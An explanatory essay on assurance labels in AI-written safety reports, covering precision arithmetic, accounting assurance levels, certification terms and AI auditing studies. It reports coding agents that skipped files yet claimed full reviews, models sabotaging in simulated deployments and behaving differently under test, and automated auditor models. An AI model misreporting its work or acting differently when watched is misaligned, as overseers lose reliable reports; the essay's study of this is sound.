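# Assurance language on machine-generated safety reports and how readers over-trust it

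## What these reports are and when trust in them exceeds the evidence

A machine-generated safety report is a document about a system's safety or security in which an AI system mainly wrote the findings or conclusions, whether or not a person signed it. Such reports often carry assurance labels, which are words or marks like "certified", "confirmed" or "complete" that indicate that the claim beside them was checked. A label saves the reader from redoing the check. How much trust a label deserves depends on the claim's evidential basis, meaning the tests, records and checks that support it. Experiments can test whether labels lead people and AI systems to believe more than that basis warrants, and some have found no such effect. These experiments need a measure of how much belief a given label deserves.

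### Four kinds of report

In a vulnerability scan, an AI system searches source code for security flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, which is built on its Claude models, attaches a suggested patch to each "validated" finding. Open-source projects now receive a growing number of such reports, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, since anyone can run a capable model on a codebase and forward the output.

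A compliance report measures an organization's controls against a standard such as SOC 2, a common audit framework for companies that hold customer data. The startup Delve automates much of this work. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a dispute over how the reports for Delve's customers were produced.

Code and release reviews end in advice on whether to merge or ship. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a coding agent examines a payments service and returns a go or a no-go.

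The last kind is an audit of one AI model by others. In Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, an auditor model stages a scenario for the target model, simulates the target's tools, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript against a rubric. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 bases part of its alignment assessment on an "automated behavioral audit". Google DeepMind's equivalent, *Gram* (2026), tested Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave them a motive for sabotage, and found misbehavior in about 2–3% of runs.

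### From evidence to reader

All four kinds pass information along the same chain, and some of it can be lost at each step. The chain starts with evidence, such as a crash log. Next come a finding ("this function writes past the end of its buffer") and a conclusion ("this is a high-severity vulnerability"). The report then gets a label, perhaps "confirmed", and a reader has to decide whether to drop other work and patch.

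Some evidence about a model's behavior never reaches the report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, note that models now distinguish test settings from real deployment more often than before, so an audit transcript may be a poor sample of how a model behaves in use. The auditor's resources may also matter. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment that gave a Petri auditor an external codebase or transcripts of the target's earlier behavior. Neither resource had an effect that generalized strongly, and the paper presents this as a sign of how sensitive these audits are to experimental conditions.

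Other evidence is in the system's own record but is left out of the report. Smyth and colleagues examined 1,140 file reviews by twelve models and found that agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the omission.

A finding should also point to its evidence so that others can check it. *EAIR* (2026), a study of auditor models examining teams of AI agents, compared structured reports with free-text ones. Of 100 free-text reports, 55 omitted the step identifiers that link a finding to a moment in the record. A finding without an identifier may still be true, but the reader has to search the whole run to verify it.

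Drawing conclusions from findings requires judgment, most visibly in rating severity. In May 2026 Anthropic published results for 1,752 open-source flaws that its Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. Human assessors, nearly always from outside security firms, found that 90.6% were real but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 62.4%. Maintainers, who know what their software is for, agreed even less often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for a vendor of vulnerability data, and findings with a published maintainer rating are a small and possibly unusual subset, but Anthropic's own figures also show the model rating severity higher than people did.

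A report can also state conclusions that are not based on findings at all. An anonymous whistleblower alleged that Delve's process produced audit conclusions before any independent testing. IANS Research reports that Delve denies the allegations and says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. If the allegation is right, readers could not tell from the finished report that the conclusions came first.

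The label then reduces a conclusion to a word or a number. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities as of November 2, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, which gives the headline rate of 94.2% "true positives". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines that rate to include duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix. The rate also covers only the sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed, and the program prioritizes severe ones. Of the 5,087 findings sent to maintainers, 3,225 went directly, without the firms' check. Anthropic discloses all of this, but a reader who remembers only the 94.2% figure loses most of that context.

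The last loss occurs when someone reads the report. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems professionally. Before acting on an AI-assisted audit, they wanted to know what it had covered, how each finding came about, and whether they could rerun a successful attack after a fix. Many readers ask for less. Hodge (2026), in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, relays a survey result that compliance teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This correlation could also arise if generally careless teams both skip checks and incur more fines.

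### Over-trust and label precision

Label precision, written q, is the share of claims carrying a given label that turn out to be true. A reader's credence, c, is how strongly the reader believes such a claim after seeing the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over-trust is the difference:

over-trust = c − q

Trust is deserved, however high it is, when it is close to the rate at which the reports prove correct. Of the candidates that Claude put forward and outside firms reviewed, 94.2% were real bugs by the dashboard's definition. Someone who was 94% sure of such a candidate before the review was right to trust it that much. Someone who was only 50% sure under-trusted it by 44 points and might have left a real hole open as a result. A reader who is 90% sure that a flaw is serious because Mythos Preview rated it high or critical over-trusts that rating by about 28 points, since human assessors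 upheld 62.4% of those ratings.

Under this definition, how much a label raises belief is separate from whether readers over-trust the report. A label can raise belief substantially without causing over-trust, as long as belief does not exceed q. If readers already believed too much, over-trust can persist even when the label has no effect on them.

Precision depends on the claim being assessed. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl agreed that 41 of 45 AI-reported "vulnerabilities" were problems of some sort but accepted only 5 as vulnerabilities. The batch's precision is therefore 91% if the label means "a problem of some sort" and 11% if it means "a vulnerability". Precision is also an average over a class of claims, so a reader who has rerun a particular exploit knows more than the label conveys and can reasonably hold a credence above q.

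### Working out the precision of a label

Three quantities determine q. The base rate p is the share of claims that are true before anyone applies a label. The label goes to a share s of the true claims and, by mistake, to a share f of the false ones. Out of N claims, then, s·p·N are true and labeled, while f·(1−p)·N are false and labeled. Dividing the true labeled claims by all labeled claims gives Bayes' rule:

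q = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Suppose that 5% of a scanner's candidate flaws are real (p = 0.05), and that a check confirms 90% of the real ones (s = 0.9) and 10% of the rest (f = 0.1). Of 1,000 candidates, 50 are real, and the check confirms 45 of them. It also confirms 95 of the 950 that are not real. So 45 of the 140 confirmed candidates are real, a precision of 32%. A reader who hears that the check is right nine times in ten, and concludes that each confirmed flaw has a 90% chance of being real, overestimates that chance by 58 percentage points.

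Precision is this low mainly because the base rate is low. With the same check and p = 0.5, it would be 90%. A label that was reliable on one codebase may therefore be much less reliable on another where few real flaws remain, even with the same checker. When true claims are rare, reducing false confirmations also improves precision more than catching more true claims does. Raising s to 1 increases precision from 32% to only 34%, while halving f increases it to 49%.

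Measured values of f can be far higher than 0.1. In *EAIR*, one auditor setup filed findings on 42 of the 56 runs (75%) that the experimenters had classed as negative. Some findings on negative runs in that study traced to a real weakness in one of the workflows, so 75% is better treated as an upper limit on f than as an estimate of it. If f were 0.75 and the other values stayed as above, precision would be 6%, barely more than the base rate, and a reader would learn almost nothing from the label.

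The same arithmetic applies to the word "complete". In the runs that Smyth and colleagues collected, agents opened every file in 366 of 1,140 cases, so p is 32%. They falsely claimed a full review in 409 of the other 774, so f is 53%. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so (s = 1), only 47% of the claims would be true. The real figure could be lower, and the study's standard was lenient, since a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as opened.

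### What a second check adds

An obvious remedy is to check each claim again and keep the label only for claims that pass both checks. If the second check has the same s and f as the first, how much it helps depends on whether the two checks make mistakes on the same claims. Their errors are independent if false claims that pass the first check are no more likely than other false claims to pass the second, and the same holds for true claims.

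If the two checks make independent errors, the second passes 90% of the true claims that survived the first and only 10% of the false ones, which raises precision from 32% to 81%. If the second check only repeats the first one's verdicts, precision stays at 32%. The table gives the counts for 20,000 claims, of which 1,000 are true, and includes a middle case in which the second check repeats the first verdict half the time and is independent otherwise.

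| Checks passed | True claims labeled | False claims labeled | Label precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 900 | 1,900 | 32% |
| Two, second copies the first | 900 | 1,900 | 32% |
| Two, second copies half the time | 855 | 1,045 | 45% |
| Two, independent errors | 810 | 190 | 81% |

Before any check, the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 19. Each independent pass multiplies them by s/f, here 9, giving 9 to 19 and then 81 to 19. A pass that repeats an earlier verdict multiplies them by 1. Three independent checks would bring precision to 97%, whereas ten copies of one check would leave it at 32%. An extra check therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of earlier checks. The middle row is perhaps the more useful warning, since copying half the time removes well over half of the gain from a second check. Yet a report could describe all three two-check rows as "reviewed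 twice and confirmed". A reader who assumes the checks were independent will give the claim an 81% chance of being true, which is 49 points too high if the second check was a copy.

In practice, checks fall somewhere between the extremes. *CUAAudit* (2026) had several vision-language models judge whether computer-using agents had finished their tasks, and the judges disagreed substantially in the harder environments. They were clearly not copies of one another, but wherever they disagreed, at least one was wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) had five models look for faults in a set of biology test questions. Their pooled findings exactly matched 83.3% of the faults that experts had corrected, compared with 45.8% for one of the five, Gemini 3.0 Flash, working alone. The extra models helped, but all five missed one question's ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", and missed it again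 after the experimenters supplied summaries of how agents had handled the tasks, so adding more models with the same blind spot would not have helped.

Human reviewers can also repeat a machine's judgment, because people tend to accept its output instead of checking it (automation bias). Park and colleagues had 71 students audit a shopping assistant with help from an AI detector and an AI report writer. When the detector flagged a failure, the student chose the same category as the detector in 264 of 275 cases. This agreement is weak evidence of automation bias on its own, because two accurate judges would also agree. The written reports are stronger evidence, since students submitted 150 of 160 AI drafts unchanged. A human name on such a report suggests that someone checked it independently, but most of these drafts may have had little independent checking.

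## Levels of assurance: what an audit opinion promises

Accountants have precise terms for how much checking went into a signed report and how much confidence a reader can take from it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), contains the main international rules for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements. Practitioners apply it to claims about matters such as sustainability or compliance with a law, and it could also cover claims about the safety of an AI system.

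### The parts of an assurance engagement

Every assurance engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, such as a company that runs a payments service, answers for whatever is under examination. The practitioner, usually an accounting firm, examines it. The intended users, such as the company's customers, rely on the result. The IAASB does not let the practitioner double as the responsible party or as a user, and the responsible party cannot be the only user. A company that has its own coding agent review its release may learn a great deal, but the review is not an assurance engagement because nobody independent of the company takes responsibility for the conclusion.

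An AI system cannot act as the practitioner on its own, because the practitioner is by definition one or more people or a firm, bound by a code of ethics that includes independence and by a system of quality control. Someone also has to sign the report. Practitioners may use the work of outside experts but keep sole responsibility for the conclusion, and the same presumably applies when they use an AI tool.

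The practitioner compares a subject matter, such as the service's access controls, with criteria, the benchmarks for judging it. Often the company makes this comparison first and publishes a statement of the result. The practitioner then decides whether that statement contains a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to affect users' decisions.

The result can depend on the criteria. Most of the AI-reported flaws in curl, for example, were real problems but not vulnerabilities. The IAASB's standard requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to users. A report that calls a system "safe" without naming a criterion does not meet this requirement, however much testing went into it.

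The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. A million log lines would be useless if they came from the wrong server. Practitioners must weigh evidence both for and against the company's statement, and keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand what they did and found. They may not date the report before the day they obtained the evidence for it. The whistleblower alleged that Delve's process produced conclusions before the testing, which would reverse that order.

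The conclusion has to be in writing. A practitioner may also use a symbol, such as a "certified" badge on a website, but only if users can readily get the full report, for instance through a link.

### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and none

The two levels of assurance differ in how much risk remains that the practitioner will give an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement. This definition of risk excludes false alarms, in which the practitioner reports a misstatement that doesn't exist, so the levels concern only what an audit misses.

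In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and then gives a positive opinion. One of the IAASB's examples reads, "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." Reasonable assurance is still less than certainty, because practitioners test only selected items and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

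In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts more risk and does less work. They may mostly question staff and compare trends, with little or no testing of controls. The conclusion takes a negative form: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company broke the law.

Read literally, "nothing has come to our attention" commits its writer to very little. A coding agent that opened one file out of fifty could truthfully report that nothing had come to its attention. The phrase means more in an accountant's report because the accountant has duties. The accountant must plan enough work to reach a meaningful level of assurance, and must pursue any sign of a material misstatement until it is clear whether there is one. The accountant must also describe the work in the report and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance.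 If an AI system uses the phrase without taking on these duties, readers can rely only on its literal meaning.

Even in an accountant's report, "limited assurance" can mean anything from slightly more than an "inconsequential" increase in users' confidence to just below reasonable assurance. Two reports with identical conclusions can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. For this reason, the summary of procedures is ordinarily longer in a limited assurance report than in a reasonable assurance one. A reader who skips the summary cannot tell where in the range the report falls.

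Agreed-upon procedures give no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner reports the factual results without a conclusion. For example, the report might state that the practitioner compared 40 user accounts with the staff list and found three that belonged to former employees. Readers have to decide what that implies about access control. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner chooses the procedures and may have to add more if something looks wrong. Many machine-generated reports are closer to agreed-upon procedures, since the user's prompt sets the steps and the system lists the results. "Complete" on such a report can mean only that the system carried out the listed steps, which may not have been sufficient.

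### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed conclusions

A practitioner who finds no material problem gives an unmodified, or "clean", conclusion. Otherwise, the practitioner modifies the conclusion in one of three ways, depending on whether they found a misstatement or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the effect is pervasive. An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular parts of the information, covers a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to users' understanding.

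| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The information contains a misstatement | Qualified conclusion | Adverse conclusion |
| The practitioner could not get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion | Disclaimer of conclusion |

A qualified conclusion is clean "except for" a stated matter. If the payments company claims to encrypt all its databases and one is unencrypted, the practitioner might qualify the conclusion for that database. If most are unencrypted, the practitioner gives an adverse conclusion, meaning that the company's claim is wrong. If the company has lost most of its configuration records, the practitioner disclaims, which means giving no conclusion. A disclaimer gives the reader no assurance, but it is not a finding against the company.

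The second row of the table covers scope limitations, which exist when the practitioner cannot obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, for example because records were accidentally destroyed or the company refuses access. Being unable to perform one procedure is not a scope limitation if another can supply the evidence. Where a limitation remains, the IAASB requires the practitioner to qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw. A modified report must have a section describing the matter behind the modification, and if the practitioner also knows of a material misstatement, the report must describe both. If the company proposes terms that would limit the scope enough to lead to a disclaimer, the practitioner must refuse the engagement unless the law requires it.

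Selective testing is a normal part of assurance work, so the agents in Smyth and colleagues' study that left files unread would not have broken an accountant's rules by that alone. Most of them failed by not disclosing the unread files in their reports. An accountant who read 30 of 50 files would have to judge whether 30 were enough, modify the conclusion if they were not, and in either case summarize the work without overstating it.

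### The audit risk model

Auditors of financial statements often express the risk that remains after an audit as a product:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that a material misstatement exists and neither the company's controls nor the auditor catches it. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a misstatement arises before any controls are applied. Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor then misses it. The auditor directly influences only DR, by doing more or better work.

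Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5% and judges inherent risk to be 0.8 and control risk to be 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. Out of 1,000 such engagements, 800 would have a material misstatement without controls. The controls would prevent or correct the misstatements in 400 of them, and the auditor could miss no more than 50 of the remaining 400. If the company had no working controls, control risk would be 1 and the limit on detection risk would halve to 6.25%. If limited assurance meant an audit risk of, say, 20%, and control risk were still 0.5, the auditor could miss half of the misstatements that got past the controls.

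The IAASB names all three components in its standard but does not multiply them, and it treats assessing them as a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement. The formula is probably most useful for seeing what a claimed level of assurance depends on.

DR refers to misstatements that the company's controls have already missed. These may be harder to find than the average misstatement, especially if the company and the auditor use the same AI model. Suppose the auditor would miss 100 of the 800 original misstatements, or 12.5%. If the company's controls also miss all 100, the auditor misses 100 of the 400 that remain after those controls, or 25%. Audit risk is then 10%, twice the target, even though the auditor's average miss rate looked low enough.

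An audit risk of 5% also does not always mean that 5% of clean opinions are wrong. In the original example, 50 of the 1,000 engagements end with an undetected misstatement. If the companies correct everything the auditor finds, all 1,000 receive clean opinions and the precision of the label "clean" is 95%. If they correct nothing, the 350 companies with detected misstatements receive modified opinions. The other 650 opinions are clean, but 50 of them are wrong, which lowers precision to 92%. (Both figures assume that the auditor raises no false alarms.)

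### Can an auditor model state a level?

If an auditor model does the examining and nobody has measured its miss rate, then arguably nobody can state a level of assurance based on its work. With IR and CR as above, DR could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so audit risk could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. That range includes reasonable assurance, limited assurance and an audit that adds nothing.

Requiring a known miss rate before anyone states a level of assurance would rule out most human audits too. Human auditors seldom know their own miss rates, and the IAASB accepts that the level of assurance is not ordinarily quantifiable. But their judgment has some basis, since firms have long experience of what a given procedure tends to catch. A newly released model has little track record, and its mistakes may not resemble a person's. So it seems right to require some evidence of what a model misses, though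 not an exact figure, before anyone states a level of assurance that relies on its work.

Testers can obtain that evidence by planting known defects in the material, running the auditor model and counting how many it misses. If its true miss rate were 12.5%, the limit in the example, it would have less than a 5% chance of finding all of 23 planted defects. Finding all 23 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below that limit. If the model misses one, the testers need 37 defects in total for the same conclusion. If the company has no controls and the limit is 6.25%, they need 47 with no misses.

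These are small numbers, and the harder task is choosing the right defects. The calculation treats each defect as an independent trial, so testers might learn little more from 23 variants of one bug than from a single bug. The planted defects also have to be about as hard to find as real ones, and ideally some would have already passed the company's own checks, because of shared blind spots. A low miss rate on known kinds of defect is weak evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant.

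The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), relies on similar reasoning in a worked example in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), about a hypothetical tool that picks out risky contracts for auditors to test. No person reviews its choices contract by contract, so the firm treats the tool's performance in advance testing as a good proxy for its performance in use. The FRC recommends testing on edge cases and diverse cases as well as ordinary ones, because it is hard to predict where such a tool will do badly. A miss rate measured before an update may not hold afterwards, and the FRC suggests that firms consider approving a tool again after an update that materially changes its performance.

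### How readers can misread an opinion

The expectation gap is the accounting profession's term for the difference between what an audit promises and what readers believe it promises. Audit vocabulary may contribute to it. "Reasonable" assurance sounds modest but is the higher level, and a reader could take "limited" to mean that the auditor examined a narrow topic. Readers may also overlook that a clean opinion covers only material misstatements, judged by the stated criteria. An opinion that controls worked last year does not promise that they work now.

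Mistaking limited assurance for reasonable assurance can produce a sizable error. Suppose limited assurance means an audit risk of 20% and companies correct whatever the auditor finds. A clean conclusion is then correct 80% of the time. A reader who makes this mistake and believes the conclusion with 95% confidence over-trusts it by 15 percentage points, even though every word in the report is accurate.

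The IAASB anticipates misreading in several of its rules. It warns against vague claims such as "by reference to ISAE 3000", which may wrongly suggest full compliance. The summary of the work must not be ambiguous or embellished. When a law dictates the wording of a report, practitioners must consider whether users might misunderstand the conclusion. If extra explanation would not help, they must turn the job down unless the law requires them to accept it. These rules show that the IAASB took misunderstanding seriously, but not how common it is or how well the required wording prevents it.

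Specialists can also misread a result. The FRC gives the example of an AI tool that checks contracts for leases and summarizes any it finds. Even if the tool works correctly, an auditor might mistake its output for a summary of the whole contract and so fail to look for other obligations.

Some providers avoid regulated terms. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware explains that "assurance" is a regulated term in many cases, so the company calls its product an "evaluation report". Supkis Cheek also cautions against the name "AI audit", which could mean an audit of an AI system or a financial audit that uses AI. A more neutral title reduces the risk of misusing a legal term, but readers still need to find out who did the evaluation and how thoroughly.

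### Assurance levels for AI companies

Accountants' levels describe how much risk remains, but they do not specify what access an auditor needs to a company that builds advanced AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to fill this gap. They note that most outside assessments now use publicly available information and products. Outsiders seldom learn the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether someone softened or withheld bad results. When developers grant more access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

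The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts without checking. The last column of the table follows from how the levels build on one another.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor does | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI | Relies more heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly to the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company says, and many risks at the level of the whole company |
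| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies | Gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses company-level risks more fully | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in some material way |
| AAL-3 | Not yet technically or organizationally feasible | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes | Material deception is harder but still possible |
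| AAL-4 | Not yet technically or organizationally feasible | Can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Changes to the systems after the audit |

In the audit risk model, deception limits how far an auditor can reduce detection risk at the lower assurance levels. If a company shows the auditor a safer version of a model than the one it uses internally, more tests on that version will not reveal the difference. An AAL-1 audit might therefore test a system thoroughly and still miss the company's most serious problem.

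An AAL indicates how far readers can rely on the auditor's findings, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit that uncovered serious security failures would justify more confidence in its findings than an AAL-1 audit that found none, even though the AAL-2 findings are worse for the company. A headline such as "company achieves AAL-2" could easily lead readers to think that the auditor had found the company safe. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, which would help readers who read past the headline.

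The proposal would also give auditors more freedom than many assessments do now, by letting them set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating tests the company has chosen. An assessment in which the company picks the tests and the assessor reports the scores is close to agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance in the accountants' sense.

Timing is the other main difference from an ordinary audit. AI systems change so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when they no longer hold. An accountant's report is dated, so readers know the auditor considered events up to then. A date is less useful for a fast-changing system, because readers also need to know whether the company has updated the model since.

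### What the 2026 guidance asks of auditors who use AI

Auditors now use AI in their own work, and regulators and professional bodies have begun to advise them on it. In March 2026 the FRC announced guidance on generative AI and "agentic" systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with some autonomy. The announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator.

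The FRC distinguishes three ways AI can damage an audit. The tool's output may be deficient, for example because a language model invented or left out information. The auditor may misuse sound output. Or the firm's methodology may let auditors rely on the tool more than auditing standards allow, even if the tool works and staff follow the instructions.

Overestimated assurance is the main methodology risk in the FRC's contract example. The tool's language model extracts signs of risk from each contract, such as refund terms or contingent payments. A separate component turns these into a score, and auditors examine the contracts above a threshold. The assurance this gives depends on how well the tool selects contracts and how well the auditors test them. Suppose the tool selects 90% of the contracts with errors and testing finds 95% of the errors in the selected ones. Together they catch 85.5%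 and miss 14.5%, which is above the 12.5% limit in the earlier example. A firm that believed the tool selected 98% would calculate a miss rate of 6.9% and wrongly conclude that it was well within the limit.

In another of the FRC's hypothetical examples, a firm uses a tool to summarize the minutes of board meetings but still requires auditors to read the minutes themselves, because it judges that current models might not be consistent enough for a lighter review. Since a person reads everything, the firm can tolerate more errors from the tool. More generally, testing, design, staff training and human review can partly substitute for one another. Automation bias weakens human review, so the FRC repeatedly tells firms to train staff about it. One check it suggests is for reviewers to form their own view of some or all of the material before comparing it with the output.

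The FRC is more optimistic about AI systems that check AI systems. It accepts that a model can meaningfully review its own output if the second prompt sets different priorities. That may be so, but a new prompt does not give the model new knowledge, so the review may repeat the original errors. The FRC also notes that a different model may catch problems the first one misses. Using a different model seems safer where the stakes are high.

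The guidance sets no maximum error rate. Firms decide how many deficiencies to tolerate when they establish that a tool works as intended for a particular use, a process the FRC calls "certification". A firm certifies a tool for its own staff, and no outside certifier is required. Two firms could both truthfully call a tool "certified" after very different amounts of testing. The FRC is more explicit about the web version of the guidance, which carries a notice that an AI tool converted it from a PDF and that no human has verified the result.

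The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued a practice aid in October 2026. *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors* (Umesh, 2026) gives its title as "AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors". The first of its two parts covers companies that use AI in their financial reporting. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) says auditors should find out early how far a company relies on AI and consider risks such as poor data, bias and hallucination.

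The second part covers auditors' own AI tools. The partner in charge of an audit should understand the tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly. The AICPA plans to add more guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI. Bacudo quotes the AICPA's chief auditor, Jennifer Burns: "Ultimately, the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion."

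The FRC also holds that the human auditor is always accountable. This gives firms a reason to check their tools, since they answer for the mistakes. Accountability does not make an opinion that relied on AI more likely to be correct, and a reader cannot tell from a partner's signature how well the firm tested the tool. US audit standards may change on this point. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the audits of US public companies, asked in 2026 for comments on how to update its standards for AI in financial reporting.

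## Attestation and certification: who vouches for what

Accountants and certification bodies issue formal statements that a claim has passed a check. Companies also issue them about themselves, and computers sign some automatically. In casual use, "attested" and "certified" can refer to any of these, so a reader has to find out who made the statement and what it covers.

### The standard definitions

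ISO/IEC 17000 (2020) sets out the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which means demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or organization meets specified requirements. It defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". Before the decision, someone has to collect evidence, for example by testing or auditing, and review whether it is good enough. A document issued without those steps is not an attestation in this sense, even if it is titled as one.

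The more specific terms depend on who makes the statement and about what.

| Term | Who makes the statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration (first party) | The organization that provides the thing assessed | A toy maker states that its toy meets EU safety rules |
| Second-party attestation | Someone with an interest in using it | A bank audits its software supplier and approves it |
| Certification (third party) | A body independent of the provider, with no interest as a user | A certification body certifies a company's security management |
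| Accreditation (third party) | A body that assesses the assessors | The UK's accreditation service, UKAS, finds a certification body competent and impartial |

Marks can hide these differences. The CE mark on many products sold in Europe is based on the manufacturer's own declaration, though a shopper could easily think it means outside testing. Under the EU's AI Act, systems for most of the listed high-risk uses will also need only the provider's own assessment to carry the mark.

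Certification is independent by definition, but its requirements do not have to be strict. If a scheme required only a written security policy, a certifier could accurately certify companies that ignore their policies. Accreditation bodies check certifiers' competence and impartiality but do not redo each audit, and in many countries certifiers can operate without accreditation. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so "certified by ISO" is always wrong.

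In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, an attestation exists only if the thing assessed met the requirements. Accountants use the word more broadly. In the AICPA's standards, it covers examinations (reasonable assurance), reviews (limited assurance) and even agreed-upon procedures. An accountant's attestation report can also contain an adverse opinion, so having a report doesn't mean that a company passed.

### Signatures on software and reports

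In computing, an attestation is usually a signed statement about where data or software came from. The signer's program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed. In the widely used in-toto format, the signed statement links a file's hash to a claim, such as which source code and build system produced the file. In a related technique, remote attestation, a chip measures the software a machine has loaded and signs the measurement, so a distant user can confirm what the machine is running.

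A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key signed exactly this content, but not that the content is true. The reader still has to know whose key it is and whether anyone has stolen it.

Signing protects readers against forgery. Suppose 90% of a scanner's genuine "passed" results are correct, one in five "passed" reports in circulation is forged, and half of the forgeries happen to be correct. Without signature checks, the share of "passed" reports that are correct is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. Checking signatures removes the forgeries and raises that share to 90%. Further signing can't raise it any higher, because the remaining errors are the scanner's own.

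Proof of origin offers little protection once attackers have the publishing credentials. In late March 2026, according to ComplianceHub (2026), attackers obtained the credentials for LiteLLM, a popular library that connects applications to AI models, and released two versions containing a backdoor. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. A check that looked only at the account would have accepted them, because they came from the project's real account.

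### "SOC 2 certified"

A SOC 2 examination produces an accountant's attestation report, not a certificate, though many companies describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The accountant examines a company's controls over customer data against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company designs its own controls, so two companies can have SOC 2 reports on very different safeguards.

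The different parts of the report also have different authors. The company's management supplies the description of the system and signs a statement that it is accurate. The company also lists its controls, usually with advice. The accountant designs the tests of those controls, records the results, and writes the opinion. A reader who finds a safeguard in the description therefore has to check whether it is also among the tested controls.

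The opinion in a SOC 2 report may be qualified or adverse, and a report with a clean opinion can still list failures in individual tests. Asking whether a company has a SOC 2 report is therefore a poor way to screen it, since a company with an adverse opinion can truthfully say yes.

Reports come in two types. Suppose a company says managers review everyone's access rights each month. In a Type I report, dated June 30, the accountant concludes that the procedure was suitably designed and in place on that day. In a Type II report covering January to June, the accountant also tests whether managers carried out the reviews, usually by sampling some months. A company could get a clean Type I report and never hold another review. Both types normally give reasonable assurance, but about different things.

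### What an ISO 27001 or 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews an organization uses to manage security. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for organizations that develop or use AI. A certification body audits the system in two stages, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and audits the system again at least once a year during that period.

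An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organization's AI management system within a stated scope, which might be one office or one line of business. A certified AI developer has shown an auditor that it has, among other things, a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems. The certificate does not show that any model passed a safety test, and the developer may have used that process to accept a serious risk.

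ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for certification bodies, addresses this confusion. Certified companies may not put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. They also may not put it on laboratory test or inspection reports, where readers could take it as support for the results. A security company that printed its ISO/IEC 27001 mark on AI-written scan findings would encourage the same mistake.

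### An AI agent's signed scan

Suppose a coding agent changes a program, scans its own change, writes "security scan passed" and signs the statement. The ISO/IEC definitions refer to persons and organizations, so the organization that deployed the agent is the party making the claim. If that organization also produced the program, the claim is at most a first-party declaration, and only if it is based on a review and a decision.

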